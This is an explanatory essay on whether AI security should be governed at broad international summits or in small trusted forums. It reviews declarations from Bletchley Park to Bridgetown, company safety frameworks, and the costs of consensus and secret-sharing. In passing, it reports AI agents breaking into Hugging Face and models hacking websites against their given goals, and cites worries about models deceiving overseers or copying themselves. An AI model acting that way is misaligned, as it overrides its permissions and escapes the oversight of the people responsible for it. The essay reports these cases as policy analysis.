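# Global summit or standing trusted forum: where should countries govern AI security?

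## What is being compared, and what would the forum have to decide?

Since 2023, governments have discussed the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence mainly at large summits. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the later ones. In November 2026, the United Nations and Barbados added a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. A broad summit is a short, high-profile meeting of many governments, companies and other groups that usually ends in a public declaration. Its critics prefer a trusted forum, which is a body with restricted membership that meets regularly, keeps its staff and records between meetings, and has rules that let members share sensitive information.

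Three meetings in 2027 make this a practical choice. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in New York in May, Switzerland hosts an AI summit in June, and the United Kingdom hosts the G20 group of large economies in Manchester in December. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, listed these dates in an interview with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues for using the British G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control of AI, provided that Washington and Beijing support the effort.

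Critics of the summits think security questions should be handled in smaller groups. *Do AI summits work?* (Chatham House, 2026) judged the New Delhi summit too crowded to advance governance and advised governments and experts to work out solutions in small settings before taking them to the big gatherings. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that security risks need separate channels, because a meeting that also takes on investment, diversity and social harms will produce weak results on all of them. The case for the trusted forum is that states will reveal what they know about dangerous models, and accept limits on their own companies, only among a few partners they trust.

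Defenders of open processes answer that a small forum excludes most of the people at risk. Gill argued for meeting in Barbados on the grounds that the countries most exposed to a global problem should help shape the decisions about it, and that AI can do damage wherever someone deploys it without safeguards, even far from the laboratories of the United States and China. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) similarly objects that the private channel those two countries agreed on in September 2026 may lower the risk of miscalculation between them but does nothing for verification or for anyone else. The case for the open forum is that AI crosses every border, so rules that a few states write among themselves will lack the consent and reach needed to stop the harm.

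### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo, uses the related term "advanced AI", which includes specialised systems as powerful as the best of today's. Both definitions change as the technology advances, which makes it harder to write rules. A model at the frontier now will no longer count as frontier AI once stronger ones appear, but it will be just as useful to an attacker.

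AI security is protection against severe harm from advanced AI. The harm may come from people misusing or stealing a model, from attacks by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), or from humans losing control of AI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models, and the UN's scientific panel on AI concluded, according to The Tribune, that existing safeguards were failing.

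"AI safety" is a wider and older label than "AI security". Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down AI Safety* applies it to issues ranging from catastrophic risks to bias, inequality, privacy and accountability. The two roundtables that Gill described for the Bridgetown safety summit show this breadth. One dealt with evaluations, incidents and preparedness, and the other with access, inclusion and the representation of languages and cultures.

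An AI security institute, which some countries call an AI safety institute, is a government body that tests advanced models. These institutes depend heavily on cooperation from developers. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under agreements with five companies, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the American institute's yearly budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

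An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it, cut them off or withdraw it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards. Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, as The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out, so an agreement that covers only Western developers would not cover them.

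### Three choices inside one question

Choosing between a summit and a trusted forum involves three decisions that governments can make separately: whether to include few members or many, whether to meet once or work permanently, and whether to keep proceedings public or confidential.

Velasco and colleagues see a trade-off in membership. Decisions by a universal gathering carry weight everywhere, but so many parties struggle to stay focused and agree. A limited group reaches concrete outcomes sooner but has to explain who qualifies. Their tentative core group has sixteen members, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates, and none from Africa or Latin America. They would combine this limited group with a second, wider track on the public benefits of AI.

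A permanent forum would have a secretariat to follow up on promises between meetings, but governments would have to give up some freedom. Velasco and colleagues suspect that each host's freedom to shape its own summit helped attract heads of government. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought the relationships that officials and companies formed around the Bletchley summit arguably mattered as much as the commitments announced there. If so, open meetings can help build trust, which closed meetings require for entry.

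Confidentiality is the choice that people most often confuse with size. A small body can work publicly, as the G7 leaders did when they adopted nine declarations at Évian in June 2026. A single body can also publish its test methods while withholding the details that would help an attacker.

The bodies below combine the three choices in different ways.

| Body | Members | Continuity | Proceedings |
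|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Many states and companies, at the host's invitation | Separate meetings | Public declarations |
| Paris meeting, 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies signed | One remote meeting | Public declaration |
| G7 | Seven states and the EU | Yearly, under a rotating host | Private talks, public texts |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | Sessions in 2026 and 2027 only, so far | Largely public |
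| UN cyber mechanism | All UN member states | Permanent | Largely public |
| Network of AI security institutes | Nine countries and the EU, as of 2025 | Standing | Technical work, partly published |
| US–China incident channel | Two states | Permanent, once it exists | Between governments |

The UN cyber mechanism, which deals with how states behave towards one another in cyberspace, is a standing forum open to all states, while the Paris meeting was narrow and happened once. Neither fits the usual contrast between a large one-off summit and a small permanent club. The Paris group has also grown, with 17 states and 10 developers having endorsed its text by late November, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

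The breadth of the agenda is a separate question. GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* acknowledges that a wide range of topics lets people discuss how AI issues connect, but raises the concern that it has blurred the summits' purpose. Much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint about Paris is also about the breadth of the agenda, and that part would not apply to a universal body with a narrow one.

### What counts as settled

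Governments can agree on a principle, agree on an obligation, or carry out that obligation, and the press tends to call all three "a deal".

A principle is a statement of what ought to be the case. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Written principles can bind countries almost as loosely. The Indian Express describes the existing OECD principles, UNESCO recommendations and summit declarations as "vocabulary without obligation".

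An obligation is a promise specific enough that somebody can break it. It need not be a treaty. For example, the principle that states should share information about serious incidents becomes an obligation when each member promises to notify the others within 72 hours. That obligation is carried out only when an incident happens and a ministry sends the notice.

A venue should be judged by whether the parties whose conduct matters have accepted a duty that an outsider could catch them breaking, and whether they have begun to perform it. By that test, the text from the November meeting, published by the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is mixed. Developers commit to disclose the known risks of their models, which comes close to an obligation. On incidents, the signatories only see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would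 help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties.

### The six tasks

A forum's simplest job is sharing threat information and test results. Suppose one country's institute finds that a new model can break into a common type of banking software. The forum has done this job if institutes elsewhere receive the finding within days, in a form they can compare with their own tests, and under a rule about who else may see it. The Paris signatories promised a standard format and a public repository for their non-sensitive findings, but this leaves out the sensitive findings, which a defender would most want. Institutes also can share only what they have seen. Tanner and colleagues explain that under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before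 release, but nothing compels them to.

A danger threshold is a level of capability, or of a stand-in for it such as the computing power used in training, at which extra duties begin. For example, President Biden's 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data than for others, as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* describes. A settled international threshold would consist of a written level, a test of whether a model has reached it, and a consequence if it has. In September 2026, 22 political leaders signed the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asks UN members to explore an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross set thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the signatories left the thresholds for later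 negotiation. That negotiation may be hard because a threshold presupposes some agreement about the danger, and rich and developing countries, as Goldberg writes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, differ sharply over which AI risks matter.

Containment standards set out how developers should keep a model where they intend it to be, by guarding the weights against theft, sealing off the environments in which agents are tested, and being able to shut a system down. A standard is settled when it is detailed enough for an auditor to fail a company on it and the governments that host the leading developers apply it. In Paris the companies committed to shutdown mechanisms that work even during training and internal use, but the declaration leaves the standards themselves to national authorities, some of which have not yet written any. Buyers may also want a say. Mia Mottley, the prime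 minister of Barbados, argued in Bridgetown that a government should be able to switch off the AI it has bought, and that this right should be a condition of purchase, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

Incident notification means telling other governments promptly about a serious AI failure or attack. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a discussion in which Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, named coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most critical safety infrastructure to build now. An agreement on notification would need a definition of an incident, a deadline and a named office to receive reports. Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026) reports that the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposes a 72-hour deadline.

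The US–China channel does not yet meet this measure. In November, Bessent still described it as a work in progress, in a speech covered by the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The Tribune compares the channel with the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The US and China have no shared definition of an AI incident. A more basic problem, raised in Delo's commentary, is that no US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government, which cannot share incidents it doesn't know about.

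Verification is checking that a state or company does what it has promised. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models can be written so that independent auditors can check them. The Indian Express would go further for the most capable systems, adding inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency and monitoring of the computing power developers use. Whatever the method, a company's report on itself is not enough, even if it is candid. The task is settled when inspectors outside the inspected party's control have agreed access, have used it, and have somewhere to report a bad result.

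Once governments have been notified of an AI incident, they have to manage it. If agents spread through hospital networks in several countries at once, for example, someone has to ask the developer to shut the model down, someone has to decide which networks to disconnect, and officials who may not trust one another have to agree on what is happening. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff recalls asking several years ago who is in charge if something goes wrong with AI, and finds the question still open after the UN Security Council's debate in September 2026. To settle it, a forum's members would have to name duty officers, agree who has authority over what, and run exercises together. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in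 a crisis. That may be right about treaties, but an emergency plan is of little use if governments start drafting it after the emergency has begun.

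## What have the broad AI summits settled so far?

The declarations from the four summits between 2023 and 2026 have no legal force, and governments have used them mostly to state principles. The most specific promise on security came from sixteen AI companies, which agreed in Seoul in 2024 to publish their rules for managing severe risks. Most of them eventually did, although outside reviewers rate the results poorly. Governments at the same summit planned to propose thresholds for dangerous models but have still not agreed on any.

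### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is frank about the danger for a document that both Washington and Beijing accepted. The signatories accept that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse it or fail to control it, and they name cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

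The declaration is much vaguer about what anyone should do. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write national policies suited to them, which they recognised might differ. They encouraged developers to be open, as the context allowed, about how they measure dangerous capabilities. The only item with a date was the hope of meeting again in 2024.

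The British government got more done alongside the summit than at the summit itself. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, it encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, and announced a report on the state of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first two didn't need the agreement of 28 countries, but the summit gave the government a deadline and an audience.

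In Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China signed neither, although it did not rule out taking part later, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy.

The ministers were more precise about the danger than the Bletchley signatories had been. Their statement, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), says a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped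 to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Neither the Paris statement of February 2025 nor the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Norway and Finland issued in September 2026, set these thresholds.

The Seoul leaders also agreed on a statement of intent about safety science, which led to the network of AI security institutes. They wrote that their cooperation "may include" sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents, but they did not commit any government to either.

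### The companies' promise

The sixteen developers in Seoul came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Each promised to publish a safety framework describing how it would measure and control the severe risks of its models. According to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each framework had to specify when a risk would be intolerable and how the company would stay below that point. If no safeguard could keep the risk low enough, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The frameworks were due before the Paris summit. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

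This promise named the companies, the document they owed and the deadline, so an outsider could tell if a company broke it. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

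Three-fifths of the signatories had delivered. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that all three Chinese signatories had not. That gap matters more than its size suggests because Chinese open-weight models have spread worldwide.

The Seoul summit can account for at most nine of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the twelve appeared in 2025, so they came in the last weeks before the deadline or after it. Some of these companies might have published anyway, as customers and regulators began to ask for such documents. But the timing is consistent with Seoul having spread a practice that a few developers had started on their own.

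The twelve frameworks scored poorly on content. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores aren't only due to an impossible standard.

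One of the worst results was on the central Seoul promise, to say when a risk becomes intolerable. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. SaferAI's criterion is stricter than the promise, since it requires a probability and a severity of harm. Still, many frameworks rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several measure the risk of their own model against what competitors have already released, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules.

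The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks may be natural in a field without decades of experience, and that scoring involves judgement. They also rated documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. But a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently and had done worst at protecting model weights.

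A company can also rewrite its framework at any time. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy by November 2026, with five versions that year, so SaferAI's score applies to a version that Anthropic has since replaced. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology moves this fast, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders struggle to tell whether a change improves or weakens a policy.

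The frameworks have nevertheless acquired some legal weight. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Seoul summit probably made these rules easier to write, an effect missed by critics who count only what governments sign at a summit. Nobody has shown that the summit caused the rules, but legislators could demand a document that a dozen companies had already produced.

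### The International AI Safety Report

The report that the British government announced at Bletchley became a regular publication. Bengio's team released an interim version for Seoul, where ministers resolved to support future editions. The first full edition came out in early 2025, before the Paris summit. After interim updates, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appeared in February, the month of the New Delhi summit. Work on the report has continued under four summit hosts with very different priorities.

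The report gives governments a common account of the evidence, which the Bletchley signatories had asked for. It also helps readers judge the companies' frameworks, another product of the summits. The November 2025 update explains that these frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously, and that many do not link a model's capabilities to the real-world harm it could cause. The 2026 edition cites SaferAI's assessment of the same frameworks.

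The report's usefulness for security has limits. It draws on published work such as academic papers and company policies, so it leaves out sensitive test results that governments withhold. It appears once a year, so even with updates it cannot warn anyone of an attack in progress. Bengio's team can establish that experts regard a capability as dangerous, but governments would still have to decide what to do when a model has it.

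### Paris and New Delhi

The third summit, in February 2025, was far larger, with participants from over 100 countries, according to the statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Like the texts of the earlier summits, the statement covers only civil uses of AI. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatories, including China, France and India. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* gave 61, perhaps because some countries signed late.

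The Paris summit's statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI "for people and the planet" in its title, and its priorities ranged from digital divides to jobs and energy. It listed security, alongside openness and ethics, among the qualities AI should have. The signatories did not follow up on the severe risks that ministers had described in Seoul nine months earlier.

The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The United States objected to regulation. Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but not if governments stopped developers from taking risks, as Aktuálně.cz reported. He also rejected what he regarded as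 ideological interference with free speech, and said that the Trump administration wanted the most powerful AI in the world to be American. Adding security duties to satisfy Britain might well have made the United States even less willing to sign.

A year later, both governments signed in New Delhi. By 24 February, 89 countries had signed, together with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Reports of the number of signatories range from 86 to 91 because some leave out the two organisations or the countries that joined late. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and many headlines gave the total as 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, which brought the total to the 91 reported in IANS's *91 countries and global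 organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

Under "Secure and Trusted AI", one of the declaration's seven themes, the signatories recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures and appropriate policy frameworks. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can use. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, and "risk" and "safety" do not occur at all. The signatories set no deadline and assigned no body to check what happened afterwards.

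This wording probably explains why the United States signed. Vance had objected to rules that would hold developers back, and the New Delhi text contains none. It also mentions respect for national sovereignty. Russia and Ukraine signed it, as did Iran and Israel, which suggests that none of them expected it to constrain them much.

Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes a deliberate shift from the concerns of rich countries to who gets to take part in AI at all, so it would be unfair to judge New Delhi only as a failed security summit. In a separate voluntary commitment, organisations and governments agreed to develop tests of AI systems in languages and cultures that existing tests neglect, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. This work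 also bears on safety, because a safeguard that developers have tested only in English may fail in Hausa or Tamil. But the summit gave governments no new duties on model theft, attacks by AI agents or loss of control.

### The two meetings of November 2026

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, returned to the subject on 9 November 2026 with a much smaller meeting of about 50 people, held in Paris and online. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, as well as the US Treasury Secretary and officials from the UN and the OECD. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI and Bengio also attended. The EU sent no official representative, according to the newspaper Al Bayan.

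The resulting text is the Paris Call for AI Security, which the Dutch government published as a declaration. Besides the promises on disclosure, shutdown and publication of test results, it includes a plan for a common framework to evaluate models, with special attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signatories want to build this framework on the work of the institutes' network. Governments also plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, and policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

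Macron wrote that he had secured commitments from everyone, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But not everyone who attended signed straight away. Al Bayan named six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part but were not among them. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. The Dutch version of the text lists nine governments. By 23 November, Macron was speaking of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported.

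The French presidency described the Call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments in support of a coordinated international response. Companies had also made commitments in Seoul, in a separate document, and those had a deadline, which the Call lacks. Mistral AI, one of the companies that signed in November, was still not on METR's list of published frameworks at the end of 2025. The Call does set out duties for both governments and developers in a single text.

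Like the summit declarations, the Call has no legal force. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued for giving it some by making agreement to its principles a condition for access to markets. If the larger markets adopted that condition, developers that refused to sign would lose customers, a penalty that none of the earlier texts threatened. Someone would still need to check that signatories kept their word.

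The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety followed on 23 November. According to Goldberg's interview with Gill, the UN envoy, the UN and Barbados called it because AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them, and because 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 in 2025. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers, industry leaders, heads of AI security institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, according to HeadTopics. Military uses of AI were off the agenda, and the organisers did not plan to negotiate a text.

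The main outcome was a proposal by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. He asked member states to develop a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. When he spoke to reporters at the close, he made a more modest request, asking states to begin discussions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to start those discussions.

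Gill has said that the framework would help countries build their own safety infrastructure and would not be a treaty or a regulation. In his speech, Guterres spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents and more capacity to test AI in local conditions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to a World Bank figure cited by Gill. Guterres has proposed a fund to build capacity, alongside a UN-supported network of 27 training and research centres.

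The oversight is harder to picture, because an overseer needs rules to check against and parties who have accepted them, and a framework that regulates nobody provides neither. At first, the framework would most likely produce a shared vocabulary and common tests. These would help a small country judge a model it wants to buy, but would do much less to restrain the company that built it.

### Did larger summits produce weaker texts?

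Critics of the broad summits can point out that the number of signatories roughly tripled between 2023 and early 2026 while the security content shrank.

| Meeting | Governments that signed | Most specific government plan on security |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Build shared evidence and national policies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Propose risk thresholds before the next summit |
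| Paris, February 2025 | 58 to 61 countries, by different counts | General aims only |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and the EU | Recognise a voluntary collection of tools |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Nine, then 18 two weeks later | Agree a common evaluation framework and improve incident alerts |
| Bridgetown, 23 November 2026 | No negotiated text | Call for talks on a framework |

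The first two summits do not fit the pattern well. Almost the same number of governments signed at Bletchley Park and at the Seoul ministers' session, but the Seoul text is much more precise about severe risks. China's absence may have made that easier, but ministers from India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia took part, so the group was not limited to close allies.

Weak wording may also be a cause of broad support, because countries readily sign a declaration that requires nothing of them. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi declaration after the summit, when the text was already final, so they did not weaken it. A host can weaken a draft earlier in the hope of attracting more supporters, but showing that this happened in Paris or New Delhi would require the drafts.

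Changes of government explain part of the decline. Between Seoul and Paris, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, and his administration opposed the kind of regulation that Biden's had been willing to discuss. Any smaller group that mattered would have included the United States, so it would have faced the same objection. Britain's change from a Conservative to a Labour government seems to have mattered less, since Britain complained in Paris that security got too little attention.

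The hosts' priorities explain more of the shift away from security than the number of countries attending does, because each host set its own agenda. Britain devoted its summit to safety, South Korea added innovation and inclusivity, and France added work and the environment. India put access first, so security would have received less attention in New Delhi even if only thirty countries had come.

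Commercial competition pushed in the same direction, because leaders who want developers to build data centres in their countries have a reason not to press them about dangerous models in the same week. Around the Paris summit, Macron announced plans for €109 billion of investment in AI, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion. The Indian government presented major investment commitments as one of the results of the New Delhi summit.

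Macron's two meetings are the most informative comparison, because the host was the same and Trump was president both times. The February 2025 meeting had participants from over 100 countries and produced a general statement that Washington and London would not sign. The November 2026 meeting had about 50 participants and produced a text on security with duties for developers. This supports the critics, but the second meeting also had a much narrower agenda and took place four months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack may have done more to focus the participants than the shorter guest list did. The Bridgetown meeting, which was larger and open to developing countries, also took up safety that month.

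Four summits are too few to separate these causes, since the number of participants, the agendas, the governments and the commercial stakes all changed together. But the strongest version of the critics' claim is wrong, because sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, made a promise with a deadline at a broad summit, and most of them kept it at least on paper. Governments have not accepted a comparable duty at any of the four.

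The next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, should be more informative. It will be the first since the Hugging Face attack, and it falls just over halfway through the year Guterres gave member states to develop his framework. If a large gathering there agrees on a definition of a serious incident or a deadline for reporting one, the size of the earlier summits was probably not the main obstacle. If it produces another general declaration despite the events of 2026, the critics will have a much stronger case by the time the United Arab Emirates hosts the following summit. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) gives the date of that summit as 2028.

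## Why might a large summit fail on security questions?

Critics of the AI summits argue that the format makes agreement on security harder, whoever hosts. Any government can object to the text, and nobody will reveal a secret in front of a hundred delegations. The agenda grows with the guest list, hosts want good publicity, and each new host starts again with a new team. All five problems are real, but only the one about secrets comes mainly from the number of participants. The others depend at least as much on the meeting's rules, which governments could change without inviting fewer countries.

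### The critics' case

The Paris summit in February 2025 made little room for security, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's article for RUSI. Participating organisations presented the companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the new *International AI Safety Report* was discussed in a back room. He thought trying to restore Bletchley's aims at the next summit, in India, would be a mistake because it would increase the tension between people who worry about extreme risks and those who worry about social harms.

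He proposed instead that the British and American institutes test models together before release and later bring in allied countries. States on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help the two sides reach a common understanding of the risks. He expected the United States to accept this plan more readily than a broad agreement, because rules for a few advanced models do not burden the rest of society. The November 2026 meeting in Paris only partly supports this prediction. The agenda was narrow and the US Treasury Secretary took part, but the United States was not among the first governments to sign.

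In a comment published in February 2026, as delegates arrived in New Delhi, Chatham House recommends small expert and regional meetings that draw on people from many countries. States such as Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland would promote the results, and large gatherings would take up the solutions later. Chatham House calls this "splintering to scale". One example is the effort by civil society groups to get scientists to agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks, such as bioterrorism.

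Groups like these could help define a danger threshold but could not exchange sensitive test results, because most of their members have no access to government secrets. Chatham House also warns that small gatherings can reproduce the power inequalities that already hold back AI governance, and it accepts that an imperfect summit is better than none.

The complaint about crowded agendas predates both texts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned of a "kitchen-sink approach" at the Seoul summit in 2024, when the guest list was still fairly short.

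### Consensus

AI summits have no voting rules. The host circulates a draft, governments ask for changes, and the host decides how far to go to win their signatures. A government that dislikes a passage can threaten not to sign, and it can influence the text this way even if it never signs. The threat works best for the countries the host most wants to include. In Paris, according to a report in The Times that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites, the United States insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. France did not give way on everything, since the title still called for "sustainable" AI, and the United States refused to sign.

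Consensus is harder to reach in a larger group, so organisations often remove members' vetoes as they grow. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) notes that the European Union moved towards majority voting as it admitted more members. But the paper also predicts that states will keep their vetoes when the future is uncertain, because a veto protects them from unpleasant surprises. The future of AI is highly uncertain, so governments at AI summits have good reason to keep the consensus rule, even though the number of participants makes agreement harder.

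Requiring consensus can quickly weaken an agreement as more states join. Suppose each state has a maximum level of obligation it would accept, with every level from 0 (no duties) to 1 (full outside inspection, say) equally likely. If all states must accept the same level, the least willing state determines that level. With n states, the average result is 1/(n+1), because n random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n+1 gaps of equal average length, and the lowest point lies at the end of the first gap.

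The same groups illustrate the risk to secrets. Suppose each member independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking a secret. In a group of n members, the chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Number of members | Group of about this size | Average obligation under consensus | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A small trusted forum | 0.17 | 10% |
| 29 | Bletchley Park signatories in 2023 | 0.033 | 44% |
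| 91 | New Delhi signatories | 0.011 | 84% |

The inputs are invented, so these figures don't show how demanding a real declaration would be. The calculation also leaves out most of diplomacy, in which governments bargain, compensate one another and change their minds. A government that dislikes a text can stay out of it without stopping the others. Allies tend to think alike, which makes a very low minimum less likely than it would be among countries that aren't allies. Some states are also much better than others at keeping secrets.

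In this calculation, if a majority could set the level, the average would be 0.5 with either 5 or 91 members, so the problem comes from combining a large group with a veto. Choosing the members also matters more than limiting their number. Five states picked at random would agree on 0.17, but the five most willing states out of 91 would agree on about 0.95.

The argument for a club of enthusiasts is weaker if the club has to include two particular states, whatever their views, because its average result then could not exceed 0.33. An agreement on AI security that needs both the United States and China is in this position, and leaving out the other countries would not make either of them more willing.

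### Secrets

Koremenos and colleagues observe that states are reluctant to disclose information that could make them more vulnerable. AI test results often contain such information. A report that a model can break into banking software is useful to thieves as well as to the bank's engineers, at least until the engineers fix the flaw.

A large group can discourage governments from sharing security findings even if nothing has leaked. Each government considers who will be in the room, expects a leak, and either withholds its findings or removes the details that would have made them useful. As the group grows, the risk of a leak rises faster than the benefit of sharing, because only a few countries can test frontier models thoroughly and offer findings in return, while every additional member could leak what it hears. At a summit, the audience also includes companies that compete with one another.

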